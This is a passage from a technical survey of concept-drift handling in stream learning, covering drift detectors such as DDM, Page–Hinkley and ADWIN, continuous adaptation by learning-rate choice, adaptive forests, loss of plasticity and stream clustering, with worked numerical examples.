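People also learn from an alarm that something happened, and roughly when. If a spam filter's errors jump on a Tuesday, its operators can look for the cause. They may find a fraud campaign and warn their customers, or find broken software that retraining wouldn't fix. A model that adapts without raising an alarm gives them no prompt to look. The time between a detector's first warning and its final alarm also roughly indicates how fast the change is.

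The argument is strongest where changes are rare, abrupt and large, and where labels arrive promptly. It assumes that the alarms are mostly right, but *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* found that accuracy varied widely among 14 detectors. It also assumes that the model needs an alarm to adapt, which is not always true.

### DDM

The drift detection method, or DDM, comes from Gama, Medas and colleagues (2004), in *Learning with Drift Detection*. It relies on the idea that a learner's error rate should fall, or at least not rise, while the concept stays the same. After each labelled example, the detector does the following:

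1. It computes p_i, the model's error rate over the i examples since the last reset, and the standard deviation s_i = √(p_i(1 − p_i)/i).
2. If p_i + s_i is the lowest value so far, it stores the two numbers as p_min and s_min.
3. If p_i + s_i reaches p_min + 2 s_min, it issues a warning and starts storing examples.
4. If p_i + s_i reaches p_min + 3 s_min, it declares drift. A new model then trains on the examples stored since the warning.

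If the error rate falls back after a warning, DDM treats the warning as a false alarm and keeps the old model. The method needs more than 30 examples before its normal approximation is reasonable. Its two levels are set at 95% and 99% confidence, but those figures apply to a single test. DDM tests after every example, so the chance of a false alarm somewhere in a long stream is higher.

Suppose a filter has made 20% errors over 1,000 messages when a fraud campaign raises its error rate to 50%. At that point p_min is 0.2 and s_min is √(0.2 × 0.8/1,000) = 0.0126, so the drift level is 0.2 + 3 × 0.0126 = 0.238. If errors then arrive at exactly their average rate, after k more messages

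p = (200 + 0.5k) / (1,000 + k)

After 93 messages p is 0.2255 and s is still 0.0126, which add up to just over 0.238, and the alarm goes off. The warning came after 44 messages, so the new model starts with 50 examples.

If the stable period was 10,000 messages long, s_min is only 0.004 and the drift level is 0.212. That is a much stricter standard, yet the alarm comes after 274 messages instead of 93. The reason is that p is an average over the whole period. With ten times as much history, each new error moves the average about a tenth as far, while the rise needed for an alarm shrinks only by a factor of √10, or about 3.2. For a jump of size Δ from an error rate p, after n stable examples, the delay is roughly

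k ≈ 2√(p(1 − p)n) / Δ

as long as k is small compared with n. After 100,000 stable messages, the filter in the example would need about 850 more to set off the alarm. DDM therefore reacts most slowly in the situation that is supposed to favour detection, a long stable period followed by a sudden change.

In the original experiments, Gama and colleagues compared learners with and without DDM on eight artificial streams with 1,000 examples per concept. On one, where the labels reversed halfway, a neural network's final error rate was 1.9% with DDM and 48.9% without. A decision tree's was 8.1% and 49.0%. The learners without DDM trained on all the data so far, and by the end of this stream half of those labels were wrong, so we would expect an error rate near 50%. A perceptron, a much simpler linear model, gained little on most streams and did slightly worse with DDM on three of the eight. The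 experiment shows that forgetting helps after a full reversal, but not that an alarm is the best way to decide when to forget.

They also tried the Electricity stream. On the final day, a decision tree with DDM had an error rate of 10.4%, compared with 12.5% for a tree trained on the last year and 18.7% for one trained on everything. That day has only 48 records, so these rates are five, six and nine errors. On the final week, which is a more informative test, DDM's tree had an error rate of 19.9%, against 24.7% and 23.5% for the other two. The researchers also tried 133 training periods on the test data itself, and the best gave 19.0%. On a census dataset with no time order, where nothing should drift, DDM raised no alarm.

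DDM is also slow to detect gradual change. A variant called EDDM monitors the average distance between successive errors, which shrinks as errors become more frequent. It computes that average plus two standard deviations, gives a warning when the result falls below 95% of its highest value, and signals drift when it falls below 90%. According to *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection*, EDDM works better for moderately gradual changes and DDM for sudden ones, but noise more easily triggers false alarms in EDDM.

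### The Page–Hinkley test

The Page–Hinkley test goes back to work by Page in 1954 on quality control. It adds up the errors in excess of what the model usually makes. Let e_t again be the loss on example t, ē_t the average of all losses so far, and d a small tolerance. The test keeps a running sum and its lowest value:

m_t = m_(t−1) + e_t − ē_t − d
M_t = the smallest m so far

It raises an alarm when m_t − M_t exceeds a threshold λ. While the error rate is steady, each example lowers m by d on average, so m stays close to its minimum. After the error rate jumps by Δ, each example raises m by about Δ − d. Minato, Popineau and colleagues (2026), in *The Blind Spot Paradox*, give the resulting approximation for a version with a fixed reference rate:

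delay ≈ λ / (Δ − d)

With a threshold of 50, a tolerance of 0.01 and the jump from 20% to 50%, the delay is 50/0.29, or about 172 examples. If the reference is a running average, the new errors gradually raise it, which increases the expected delay to 189 examples after a stable period of 1,000 and 174 after one of 10,000. The delay is shorter after the longer period because new errors raise the average less when it covers more examples.

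By the same formula and with the same settings, the test needs about 5,000 examples to detect a rise of two percentage points in the error rate. A rise smaller than the tolerance should never build up a signal.

Lowering the threshold speeds up the alarm but makes false alarms more common. With a fixed reference, the delay grows in proportion to the threshold, while the expected time until a false alarm grows exponentially. An operator who expects large jumps can therefore greatly reduce false alarms by accepting a modest delay, but one who needs to catch small jumps has much less room to do so.

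### ADWIN

DDM and Page–Hinkley both compare new errors with a record that starts at the last reset. ADWIN (adaptive windowing), which Bifet and Gavaldà published in 2007, instead looks for the point at which the record should start. It keeps a window of recent losses and considers ways of cutting it into an older part with n_0 losses and a newer part with n_1. It drops the older part if the two averages differ by at least

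ε_cut = √( ln(4n/δ) / (2m) ), where 1/m = 1/n_0 + 1/n_1

Here n is the length of the whole window, and δ limits the chance of a false cut at each step. The value m is close to the size of the smaller part, so a short recent stretch has to differ a lot from the rest before ADWIN makes a cut. The window keeps growing as long as the averages agree.

Published versions of the formula differ. *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation* defines m as twice the value Bifet and Gavaldà used, which lowers the cut threshold by a factor of √2. In the example below, the first alarm would then come after 38 examples instead of 78, but the guarantee against false alarms would be weaker.

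The cut at the true change point detects the jump from 20% to 50% once ε_cut has fallen to 0.3. With δ = 0.01, this takes 78 examples after a stable period of 1,000 and 86 after one of 10,000. The old losses don't dilute the average of the newer part, which is computed separately. A longer history affects the delay only through the logarithm in ε_cut, because more possible cuts require a slightly stricter test.

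| Detector | Settings | Delay after 1,000 stable examples | Delay after 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDM | drift at 3 standard deviations | 93 | 274 |
| Page–Hinkley, running average | threshold 50, tolerance 0.01 | 189 | 174 |
| ADWIN | δ = 0.01 | 78 | 86 |

The table is useful for comparing the two columns within each row. It doesn't rank the rows, because these settings produce different numbers of false alarms.

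Testing every cut in a long window would be slow, so ADWIN groups old losses into blocks and stores only their totals. Its memory use therefore grows with the logarithm of the window's length. River, a widely used Python library for stream learning, runs ADWIN's test only once every 32 examples by default, which can delay an alarm by up to 31 more examples.

### Detecting change without labels

All three detectors need to know whether each prediction was right. *STUDD* (2021) points out that a detector has to work from the inputs alone when labels come too late or never. For example, a hospital that waits months for outcomes can still check whether this week's patients resemble those in the training data.

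*Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) describes the usual arrangement, in which the detector keeps a reference window of old inputs and a window of recent ones, and tests whether both come from the same distribution P(x). Suppose 100 of 1,000 reference messages contain the word "invoice". The user then starts a business, and the word appears in 60 of the next 200. The share has risen from 10% to 30%, a difference of 7.6 standard errors, so chance is not a plausible explanation. The detector works even if no one has opened or sorted any of those messages.

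The fraud campaign changes how many invoice messages are spam but not how many there are, so the detector still finds the word in one message out of ten. More data or a better test won't help, because if P(x) stays the same, so does the distribution of any quantity computed from the inputs alone. The chance of an alarm is therefore the same as if nothing had changed.

The same limit applies to a fixed model's outputs, because they are computed from the inputs. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) monitored indirect signs of trouble, such as the distribution of a model's scores, its uncertainty and the disagreement between models. When only the relationship between inputs and labels changed, none of these measures changed in either domain tested.

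The inputs often change along with the labels. Fraudsters may write longer messages or use new links, and a detector that monitors the inputs can detect that. But it may also raise an alarm over changes that don't affect the best rule, such as the user's new business. The risk of a false alarm also grows with the number of features tested. A detector that tests 50 independent features, each at the 1% level, has a 39% chance of at least one false alarm at each check.

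*On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data* (2017) attributes such false alarms to detectors that ignore the classifier. Its method, MD3, counts how many inputs fall in the region where the classifier is uncertain and treats a change in that count as a sign of drift. On ten datasets, four of them from cybersecurity, MD3 raised significantly fewer false alarms than detectors that compared the features directly. MD3 still can't detect the fraud campaign, because the filter was already confident when it let invoices through and remains so.

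Another approach, *Request-and-Reverify* (2018), uses a label-free test to raise an alarm and then requests some true labels to confirm it. This filters out false alarms while using few labels. However, if the first test misses a drift, the method doesn't request the labels that would reveal it.

Checking inputs can be useful even when labels are plentiful, if the aim is to monitor a process and not just to keep a classifier accurate. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023) argues that error-based detectors are generally unsuitable for monitoring, because a model's loss is only loosely linked to real drift. Suppose two equally common kinds of message are 20% and 40% spam, and the two shares swap. That is real drift, but a filter that lets both kinds through makes as many errors as before. Drift can even make a task easier. Minato and colleagues estimated the effect of five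 abrupt changes in INSECTS, a benchmark recorded by sensors from flying insects, and the error rate fell at three of them. Those three drops would not trigger a detector that looks only for rising errors.

### Resetting, retraining and replacing a part

The simplest reaction to an alarm is to delete the model and start again. *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation* says that models such as linear regression and naive Bayes require this, since all their parameters depend on all the data. A reset removes every outdated rule at once, but the new model starts with no data. If the alarm was false, starting over brings no benefit.

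Retraining on a recent window saves the new model from starting from scratch, provided the window contains the right examples. The general procedure in *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* keeps a buffer of fixed size, retrains on it after an alarm and then empties it. If the buffer holds 500 messages and the alarm comes 93 messages after the change, 407 of the 500 still have labels from the old concept. Retraining on them would mostly restore the old rule. DDM avoids this by starting its window at the warning, though in the example that leaves only 50 messages. ADWIN's own window can serve the same purpose, because its length after a cut estimates how much recent data belongs together. In each case, a faster detector leaves the new model fewer examples of the new concept to learn from.

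Replacing only part of a model preserves the rules that are still right. If spammers start using a phrase such as "Facebook support", which used to indicate legitimate mail, the filter needs a new rule for messages with that phrase and can keep the rest. A decision tree allows this because each branch handles a separate region of the inputs.

### The Hoeffding tree

An ordinary decision tree needs the whole dataset in order to choose each split. Domingos and Hulten, in *Mining High-Speed Data Streams* (2000), introduced a system that grows a tree from a stream with constant memory and constant time per example. Each leaf keeps counts of how often each feature value occurs with each class. From time to time, the algorithm uses them to compute how much information about the label each possible split would provide. It splits the leaf when the best feature leads the second best by more than

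ε = √( R² ln(1/δ) / (2n) )

where n is the number of examples at the leaf, δ is the accepted chance of a wrong choice, and R is the range of the information measure, which is 1 bit for two classes. The formula is the Hoeffding bound, which limits how far the average of n observations is likely to be from its true value. Strictly speaking, information gain isn't an average of that kind, so the bound works here as a rule of thumb.

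With δ at one in ten million, a lead of 0.3 bits justifies a split after 90 examples, whereas a lead of 0.05 bits takes about 3,200. A tree in a stable stream can therefore keep adding finer distinctions for as long as it runs. Resetting the tree discards splits that may each have taken thousands of examples, which is the best argument for resetting it only when there is evidence of a change.

The basic Hoeffding tree assumes that the concept never changes. Its leaves keep updating their counts, but it doesn't reconsider a split once made. CVFDT, a later version, continually rechecks old splits against a window of recent examples. When a split no longer looks best, CVFDT starts growing an alternative branch from that point. The alternative replaces the original only when it is more accurate on new data, so a false alarm uses some computation but doesn't reduce accuracy.

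### From warning to swap in the adaptive random forest

The adaptive random forest applies partial replacement to whole trees. It combines the votes of many Hoeffding trees, often 10 or 100. To make the trees differ, it trains each tree on each example a random number of times, six on average, and restricts each new node to a random subset of the features. A tree's vote counts in proportion to its accuracy since it began.

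Every tree also has its own detector, usually ADWIN, with a lenient setting for warnings and a strict one for drift. When a labelled example arrives, the forest takes these steps for each tree:

1. The tree predicts the label, and its detector receives the result.
2. The tree trains on the example.
3. If the detector reaches the warning level, the forest starts a background tree, which trains on every new example but doesn't vote.
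4. If the detector reaches the drift level, the background tree replaces the old one.

In this way, a new tree has some training before it votes, and the forest loses only trees whose own errors have risen. The amount of training depends on the drift. Suppose a tree's error rate jumps from 20% to 50% after 1,000 stable examples, with δ set to 0.01 for warnings and 0.001 for drift. ADWIN reaches the warning level 78 examples after the jump and the drift level after 93, so the background tree has trained on only 15 examples when it starts voting. In a slower drift, the gap between warning and swap is usually longer, so the background tree gets more training. The calculation assumes that the old tree's error rate stays at 50%, although its leaves keep learning the new labels.

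*Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* classes the forest as a passive method, one that adapts continuously, even though it uses detectors to find drift. The label is understandable because the forest would learn from every example even if its detectors never raised an alarm.

### When adaptation hides the change

This continuous learning undermines the argument that detection is useful because an alarm tells people what happened. Minato and colleagues generated streams with one abrupt change each and trained an adaptive random forest of ten trees on them. A separate test of the Page–Hinkley type monitored the forest's errors, as an operator's alarm might. With a threshold of 25, the test detected 92% of the changes that initially raised the error rate by about 33 percentage points, but only 4% of those that raised it by 50. The forest recovered from the larger changes so quickly that the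 excess errors stopped before their sum reached the threshold.

Most of the recovery came from learning in the leaves of existing trees, not from the swaps. When the researchers replayed the streams with parts of the forest switched off, this learning accounted for 98.6% of the reduction in excess errors. The swaps still affected the alarm. For changes of 33 points and a threshold of 50, the test detected none of 100 changes with the full forest and 49 with all swaps blocked.

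The share of changes missed depends on the detector. An external ADWIN that ran its test after every example missed fewer than 5% of the changes above 30 points, since it compares two stretches of the stream and doesn't need a long run of errors. Minato and colleagues also tried a forest without internal detectors or swaps. The Page–Hinkley test then missed none of the large changes, but after the most severe one the forest's accuracy was about 75%, compared with 98% for the adaptive version. An operator who wants both good predictions and a dependable alarm could run both forests, using the adaptive one for predictions and the other only to detect changes.

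## The case for adapting all the time

The forest in Minato and colleagues' experiment recovered mainly because its leaves kept learning from every example, which didn't require an alarm. Read (2018) argues in *Concept-drifting Data Streams are Time Series; The Case for Continuous Adaptation* that stream learners should rely much more on this kind of adjustment. When change is frequent or gradual, a model that keeps adapting doesn't have to determine whether or when the data changed.

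An error-based detector raises an alarm only after the model has made many bad predictions. A reset then leaves the new model with few examples, so its predictions depend heavily on which examples it happens to get. Averaging many models reduces this variation, and Read suggests this is one reason drift detectors and ensembles are so often used together. Under long, intensive drift, frequent alarms lead to frequent resets, which require ever larger ensembles.

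A model that adjusts its existing weights keeps whatever it has learned that still applies. The fraud campaign changed what the filter should do with invoices, but not with newsletters. Read accepts the case for detectors when a change is abrupt and the new concept shares nothing with the old one, but thinks this is unlikely in practice. Adapting also avoids discarding a model that was expensive to train. Read and Žliobaitė observe that deep-learning researchers try to preserve such models, whereas stream-learning researchers tend to treat models as expendable.

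### Tracking a mean that never settles

Suppose a program estimates the temperature of a cold store from a poor thermometer. Between measurements, the true temperature θ moves by a random amount with variance q. Each measurement y equals the true temperature plus noise with variance r:

θ_(t+1) = θ_t + w_t
y_t = θ_t + v_t

After each measurement, the program moves its estimate m part of the way towards it:

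m_(t+1) = m_t + a(y_t − m_t)

This is gradient descent on the squared error, and a is the learning rate. Let e_t = θ_t − m_t be the program's error just before measurement t. Substituting the first two equations into the third gives

e_(t+1) = (1 − a)e_t + w_t − a v_t

The three terms on the right are independent, so their variances add up. Once the expected squared error has settled at a steady value V, it satisfies

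V = (1 − a)²V + q + a²r

and therefore

V = (a²r + q) / (a(2 − a))

The part that contains r comes from following noise, and grows with a. The part that contains q comes from lagging behind the true temperature, and shrinks as a grows. With r = 1 and q = 0.01, the temperature typically moves by 0.1 degrees between measurements, while the thermometer is typically off by 1 degree:

| Learning rate a | Error from noise | Error from lag | Total squared error |
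|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.503 | 0.51 |
| 0.095 | 0.050 | 0.055 | 0.105 |
| 0.5 | 0.333 | 0.013 | 0.35 |

The middle rate is the best constant rate. It equals V/(V + r), which is the program's own uncertainty as a share of the total uncertainty about the next measurement. When drift is slow, the rate is roughly √(q/r).

Each change here is hard to detect because it is only about a tenth the size of the noise. Instead of using a detector, the program could keep a plain average and periodically restart it from the latest measurement. The best interval between restarts is about 45 measurements, which gives an average squared error of 0.18, 71% more than with the best constant rate. Most of the extra error comes from the first few estimates after each restart.

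Restarting works better than a constant rate when the same amount of movement comes in rare jumps. Suppose the temperature jumps by 3 degrees every 1,000 measurements and stays constant in between. The average squared movement per step is 9/1,000 = 0.009, almost the same as before, and the constant rate of 0.095 again gives an average squared error of about 0.10. A program that averages everything since the last jump, and restarts five measurements after each new one, gets about 0.05. The constant rate does worse because it keeps following noise during the long stable periods.

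### Why the rate must not decay to zero

In ordinary training on a fixed dataset, researchers usually lower the learning rate over time so that the model settles. With a = 1/t, the program's estimate is the plain average of all measurements so far. If the temperature never moves, the squared error is r/t, which falls towards zero. If it follows the random walk, the squared error is approximately

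r/t + qt/3

With the same noise and drift as before, this is about 3.3 after 1,000 measurements and 33 after 10,000. Other schedules that decay to zero fail for the same reason. At a small rate a, the steady error from lag is about q/(2a), which grows without limit as a approaches zero. Read therefore requires a rate well above zero when gradient descent is used on drifting streams, and suspects that decaying rates partly explain the method's poor reputation there.

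After an abrupt change, each measurement multiplies the remaining error by 1 − a on average. If a is constant, the error halves after ln(1/2)/ln(1 − a) measurements, which is 69 when a = 0.01, 7 when a = 0.095 and 1 when a = 0.5. If a = 1/t, halving the error takes as many measurements as the program had averaged before the change, so a program that had averaged 10,000 measurements needs another 10,000.

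With a constant rate, the estimate also lags behind a steady trend. If the temperature rises by 0.1 degrees per measurement, the estimate settles 0.1/a below it, or about 1.05 degrees when the rate a is 0.095. Read describes each gradient step as a forecast of the next concept, but a plain step only corrects the last error, without extrapolating the trend. Momentum reduces the lag by adding a fraction of the previous step to each new one. A fraction of one half would halve the lag but make the estimate follow more noise, much as doubling the rate would.

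### Windows and decaying weights

Writing out the program's updates shows that a constant learning rate is a way of down-weighting old examples:

m_(t+1) = a[y_t + (1 − a)y_(t−1) + (1 − a)²y_(t−2) + …]

With a constant rate, the weight of each measurement shrinks at every step but never reaches zero. A sliding window instead gives the last w measurements equal weight and discards the rest. For the cold store, the best window holds 17 measurements and has a squared error of 0.121, compared with 0.105 for the best constant rate.

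Windows do have an advantage after an abrupt change. A window of 20 measurements suppresses noise about as well as a constant rate of 0.095. After a jump, the window takes 10 measurements to halve the error, while the constant rate takes 7. But after 20 measurements, the window contains nothing from before the jump, while the constant rate still has 14% of the error left.

Both methods can also train more complex models. A system can refit a classifier on the last w examples, or on all examples with weights that fall exponentially with age. Jain and Shenoy (2024), in *Instance-Conditional Timescales of Decay for Non-Stationary Learning*, point out that refitting can go over the weighted data many times, unlike an online learner that uses each example once. However, refitting requires storing the old data.

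They also object to using the same rate of decay for every example, since some topics on social media stay relevant for years and others only briefly. Their method, MUSCATEL, gives an example x of age s the weight

g_1(x) exp(−a_1 s) + … + g_K(x) exp(−a_K s)

The rates a_1 to a_K are fixed and cover a wide range of timescales. A second network sets the multipliers g_k based on each example's content. It is trained to make the main model accurate on a short stretch of data just after the training period, so old examples that help with newer ones get more weight. On the CLOC photos, Jain and Shenoy report relative accuracy gains of up to 15% over other methods that reweight examples or otherwise aim for robustness. Several of those methods were not designed for drift, so the comparison probably overstates MUSCATEL's advantage somewhat.

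### Gradient descent against a forest

Read compared continuous adaptation with other approaches on four streams. The continuous learner was a linear classifier trained by gradient descent at a constant learning rate. Its inputs also included products of up to three features, which let it draw curved boundaries. One of the other approaches was an adaptive random forest of 100 trees with ADWIN detectors. Another was SAMkNN, which classifies an example by its nearest stored neighbours and adjusts how much it stores.

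| Stream | Gradient descent | Adaptive random forest | SAMkNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 85.9% | 86.2% | 79.8% |
| Forest Covertype | 92.6% | 93.9% | 93.3% |
| RTG (artificial) | 81.8% | 77.9% | 78.8% |
| Constantly rotating boundary | 95.1% | 93.6% | 96.0% |

The rotating boundary is the most direct test of the argument. The true boundary between the classes turned by 0.01 radians with every example, completing a circle about every 630 examples. Gradient descent without any detector beat the forest by 1.5 points, but SAMkNN beat both. The two real streams are weaker tests of adaptation, since repeating the last label already scores highly on both.

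The forest also took longer than the other methods, sometimes ten times as long or more, although Read notes that faster implementations exist. It struggles with continuous drift partly because its trees need many examples before they split, and the boundary can move before they have seen enough. On an artificial stream without drift, a single Hoeffding tree apparently made its first split only after about 7,000 examples, when its accuracy jumped by 10 points.

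### Choosing among several rates

The best rate depends on how fast the data change, and that speed can vary. If the cold store's drift variance falls from 0.01 to 0.0001, the best rate drops to about 0.01, and a program that stays at 0.095 has five times the lowest possible squared error. If the variance rises to 1, the best rate is 0.62, and the same program has more than three times the lowest possible squared error.

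One solution is to run several copies of the model at different rates and compare their predictions. The average squared error on the next measurement is V + r. At the original drift variance, that is 1.51 for a rate of 0.01, 1.105 for 0.095 and 1.35 for 0.5, so the copy with a rate of 0.095 predicts best. If the drift stops, the errors become 1.005, 1.05 and 1.33, and the copy with a rate of 0.01 predicts best. The system can use the predictions of whichever copy has the lowest error and try new rates close to that copy's rate.

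PoLRS applies this idea to neural networks by training three copies on every batch. Its original test on CLOC also included information about which user album each photo came from. Ghunaim and colleagues removed that information and properly tuned the simple replay baseline. PoLRS was then about as accurate as the baseline on a stream slow enough for it to train on every batch, despite using three times the computation.

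A high rate can also score well on next-step accuracy merely because it makes the network copy recent labels, so comparisons between rates should use the label delay expected in practice.

### Schedules derived for changing data

Fahrbach, Javanmard and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Rate Schedules in the Presence of Distribution Shift*, instead derived the rate from an estimate of how much the data have changed. Their measure of success is dynamic regret. For linear regression with d features, batches of B examples and noise variance σ², they track v, an estimate of the squared distance between the model's weights and the currently best ones. At each step, a simple version of their algorithm does the following:

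1. It sets the rate η to vB / ((d + 1)v + σ²d), or to a fixed maximum if that is lower.
2. It changes v by ((d + 1)η²/B − 2η)v + σ²dη²/B + 2γ√v, where γ is the distance the best weights have just moved.

The rate is high when the model's own error is large compared with the noise, as with the cold store. With 100 features, batches of 100 and a noise variance of 4, the rate is 0.0025 when v is 0.01 and 0.024 when v is 0.1. It reaches the maximum rate of 0.1 when v is about 0.45.

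If the data never shift, the schedule eventually lowers the learning rate in proportion to 1/t, as in ordinary training. If they shift every 40 steps, the rate jumps after each shift and then falls until the next one. The model therefore reacts to changes by learning faster instead of discarding its weights.

The difficulty is that γ is usually unknown. Fahrbach and colleagues suggest estimating it from how far the model's own weights have recently moved:

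γ̂_t = βγ̂_(t−1) + (1 − β)‖θ_t − θ_(t−1)‖

Here θ stands for the model's weights, and β, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly the estimate changes. When the rate is very low, the weights barely change even if the data do, so the estimate may stay too low just when the rate most needs to rise. Noise also changes the weights, which can make the estimate too high.

For other convex losses, their schedule keeps the rate between two limits that both rise with γ. The lower limit is zero when nothing shifts, so the rate normally stays where it is and doesn't decay. For non-convex losses, such as those of neural networks, they use

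η = (√(b² + 2σ²b/B) − b) · B/(Lσ²), with b = L(γ + current loss)

where σ² is now the variance of the gradients and L limits how quickly the gradient can change. With L and σ²/B both equal to 1, the rate is 0.36 when the shift and the loss add up to 0.1, and 0.73 when they add up to 1. A rise in the loss therefore raises the rate even if the estimate of γ misses the change. But on a noisy problem where the loss is always high, the rate also stays high for no good reason.

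Fahrbach and colleagues also simulated a medical instrument that classifies pancreatic cells as they pass through it. A small neural network received ten RNA measurements per cell, and the mix of cell types changed three times in 600 steps. They trained the network with Adam, a common optimiser that adjusts the step size for each weight. Of the starting learning rates they tried, 0.01 gave lower total regret than 0.001, 0.003 and 0.03, and training diverged at 0.1. A high rate helps under drift until it makes the network unstable.

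Restarting Adam at the beginning of each shift, which raised its step size, lowered the regret further. This supports keeping the weights and raising the learning rate after a change. It doesn't show that a learner needs no alarm, because the researchers knew exactly when each shift began. The experiment compared only starting rates and restarts of Adam, so it didn't test their formula for non-convex losses.

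### The server's rate in federated learning

In federated learning, many devices train on their own data and send only the resulting changes to a server. The server averages these changes and applies them to a shared model:

θ ← θ + η_s × (average change from the devices)

The server's rate η_s involves the same trade-off between noise and lag. Suppose 100 cold stores always have the same true temperature as one another, and each has a thermometer with independent noise. Averaging their measurements reduces the noise variance from 1 to 0.01, and the best rate rises from 0.095 to 0.62. A server with many devices can therefore follow changes much faster than a single device can. This works only if the devices change together. If half the stores warm up while the others cool down, the average barely moves, and no value of η_s makes the estimate right for both groups.

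### A score-driven rate

A high rate makes a model vulnerable to outliers. If the thermometer briefly reports 50 degrees too much, a program with a rate of 0.095 moves its estimate by almost 5 degrees. Urettini, Atzeni and colleagues (2026), in *Online Continual Learning for Time Series*, published in January 2026, address this with a method called NatSR. It belongs to a family known in econometrics as score-driven models, in which parameters follow the gradient of the log-likelihood of each new observation:

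w_(t+1) = w_t + η F⁻¹ ∇log p(y_t)

F is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly each combination of weights affects the predicted distribution. For a mean with normally distributed noise, the update is the same rule as in the cold store example. The researchers prove that, under fairly strong assumptions, the expected new weights are closer than the old weights to the current best weights. Neural networks may not satisfy those assumptions, and the result applies to the average update, so a single noisy step can still move the weights in the wrong direction.

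NatSR assumes that errors follow a Student's t distribution, in which large errors are more common than in a normal one. For a single mean, an error of size e then produces a step proportional to

(ν + 3)s²e / (νs² + e²)

where s is the expected scale of the errors and ν sets how rare large ones are. With ν = 50 and s = 1, this is 1.04 for an error of 1, 3.5 for an error of 10, and 1.04 again for an error of 50. The program would respond to the thermometer's 50-degree mistake no more strongly than to an ordinary error of 1 degree.

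But a sudden real change also begins with large errors, and small steps would then be a mistake. NatSR therefore adjusts the scale after every observation:

s² ← s² + α_s s²ν(e² − s²) / (s²ν + e²)

A single outlier, however large, can't raise s² by more than a factor of 1 + α_s ν. If large errors continue, s² keeps rising, which raises the limit on the size of the model's steps. For example, the limit rises by about 64% when s² goes from 1 to 4. NatSR's response is similar to that of a drift detector that waits for repeated errors, except that it grows gradually and has no alarm threshold. NatSR also replays stored examples and adds their gradients and Fisher matrix to those of the new data.

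Urettini and colleagues tested the method on seven forecasting datasets, with a warm-up on the first quarter of each and updates after every later observation. They divided the average error by that of a simple reference forecast, so lower figures are better. These are five of the datasets, with forecasts 24 steps ahead:

| Dataset | Plain gradient descent | Replay | FSNET | OneNet | NatSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
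| Transformer temperature and load, hourly | 1.50 | 1.49 | 1.08 | 1.38 | 0.97 |
| Transformer temperature and load, every 15 minutes | 2.19 | 1.82 | 1.45 | 1.91 | 1.16 |
| Weather | 1.98 | 1.90 | 1.44 | 1.73 | 1.25 |
| Electricity use | 3.12 | 3.21 | 1.42 | 0.92 | 4.01 |
| Road traffic | 1.05 | 1.07 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 1.14 |

FSNET and OneNet are networks built specifically for online forecasting. NatSR did best on five of the seven datasets and worst on the other two, electricity use and road traffic. The researchers attribute the poor results to NatSR responding too cautiously to large, sudden and lasting changes. A version that was less robust to outliers and used Adam did much better on those two datasets but worse on the others.

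On three of the datasets where NatSR did well, removing replay raised its error by 8% to 13%, while holding its adjustable scale fixed raised it by 5% to 6%. Much of the benefit on these datasets therefore came from retaining old patterns, even though the test scored only forecasts of new data.

### When a network can no longer learn

All these methods depend on the network being able to learn the new concept when its learning rate is right. Dohare and colleagues (2024) showed in *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* that a network can lose this ability. They trained networks with standard methods on long sequences of tasks, and the networks gradually became worse at learning new tasks, until they did no better than a shallow network. Unlike catastrophic forgetting, this loss of plasticity lowers the prequential score even if no old concept returns.

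One cause is that the weights into some units can stop changing. Many networks use units that output zero whenever their total input is negative. If training makes a unit's input negative for every example, the gradient for its incoming weights is zero. The update is the learning rate times the gradient, so it is zero at any learning rate. Other units can become almost unresponsive. A tanh unit has a slope of 1 when its input is 0 but only 0.00018 when its input is 5. Compensating would require a learning rate about 5,500 times higher, which would make the rest of the network unstable.

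Dohare and colleagues' remedy, continual backpropagation, regularly gives new random weights to a small fraction of the units that contribute least. The network learns continuously and needs no alarm, but it relies on many small resets. The researchers also found that penalising large weights helped.

Accuracy on new data can fall because the network has lost plasticity or because the new concept is harder or noisier. An operator can check for lost plasticity by training a fresh network of the same design on the same recent examples. If the fresh network learns them much better, the old network's weights are probably limiting how well it learns, and raising the learning rate alone may not help.

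## The case for keeping several models and grouping the data

An adaptive model can follow a changing concept, but it holds only one concept at a time. If an old concept returns, the model has to relearn it from new labels. If two concepts hold at once for different users, learning faster doesn't help, because both are current.

Suppose ten readers receive the same mix of news articles. Five like politics and dislike sport, and the other five have exactly opposite tastes. If one program predicts for all ten and receives only the article, each prediction is right for five readers and wrong for the other five, so its accuracy averages 50% however it trains. Using a separate program for each group would give every reader 90% accuracy if each program were right 90% of the time for its own group.

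To choose the right program for each reader, the system can run both on a few articles the reader has already rated and pick the one with the lower loss, which here means fewer errors. With three rated articles, this choice is wrong 2.8% of the time, and with ten, about 0.09%. If one reader in ten still had the wrong program, average accuracy would be 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 10% = 82%.

Clustering, or grouping similar items, has three uses here. Clustering the inputs can reveal that the data have changed. Clustering time periods lets a system reuse a model that suited an earlier, similar period. Clustering users lets those whose data follow the same rule train a model together.

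### Clustering the inputs

Aggarwal, Han and colleagues (2003), in *A Framework for Clustering Evolving Data Streams*, objected that earlier methods for clustering a stream in one pass mostly ignored how the data evolve. Their method, CluStream, summarises the inputs in micro-clusters, small groups of similar points. It doesn't keep the points. For each group it stores their number, the sum of their values and the sum of the squares, which are enough to compute the group's centre and spread, along with similar sums of arrival times. Huawei Noah's *CluStream*, a software guide, describes an online phase that updates these groups as inputs arrive:

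1. CluStream finds the micro-cluster whose centre is nearest to the new input.
2. If the input lies within a set multiple of that group's spread, such as twice, it joins the group.
3. Otherwise it starts a new micro-cluster. To make room, CluStream deletes a group that has received nothing recently or, if there is none, merges the two closest groups.

*Recurrent Concept Drifts on Data Streams* (Gunasekara, Pfahringer and colleagues, 2024) describes a sensor that identifies mosquitoes by their wingbeat frequency, which changes with temperature. Suppose one micro-cluster holds 100 records with an average of 500 hertz and a spread of 20. A record of 530 hertz is close enough to join it, but one of 600 hertz starts a new micro-cluster. An hour later, the first micro-cluster holds 300 records that add up to 154,000. Subtracting the original 100 records' total of 50,000 leaves 104,000 for the latest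 200, an average of 520 hertz, so the micro-cluster is moving.

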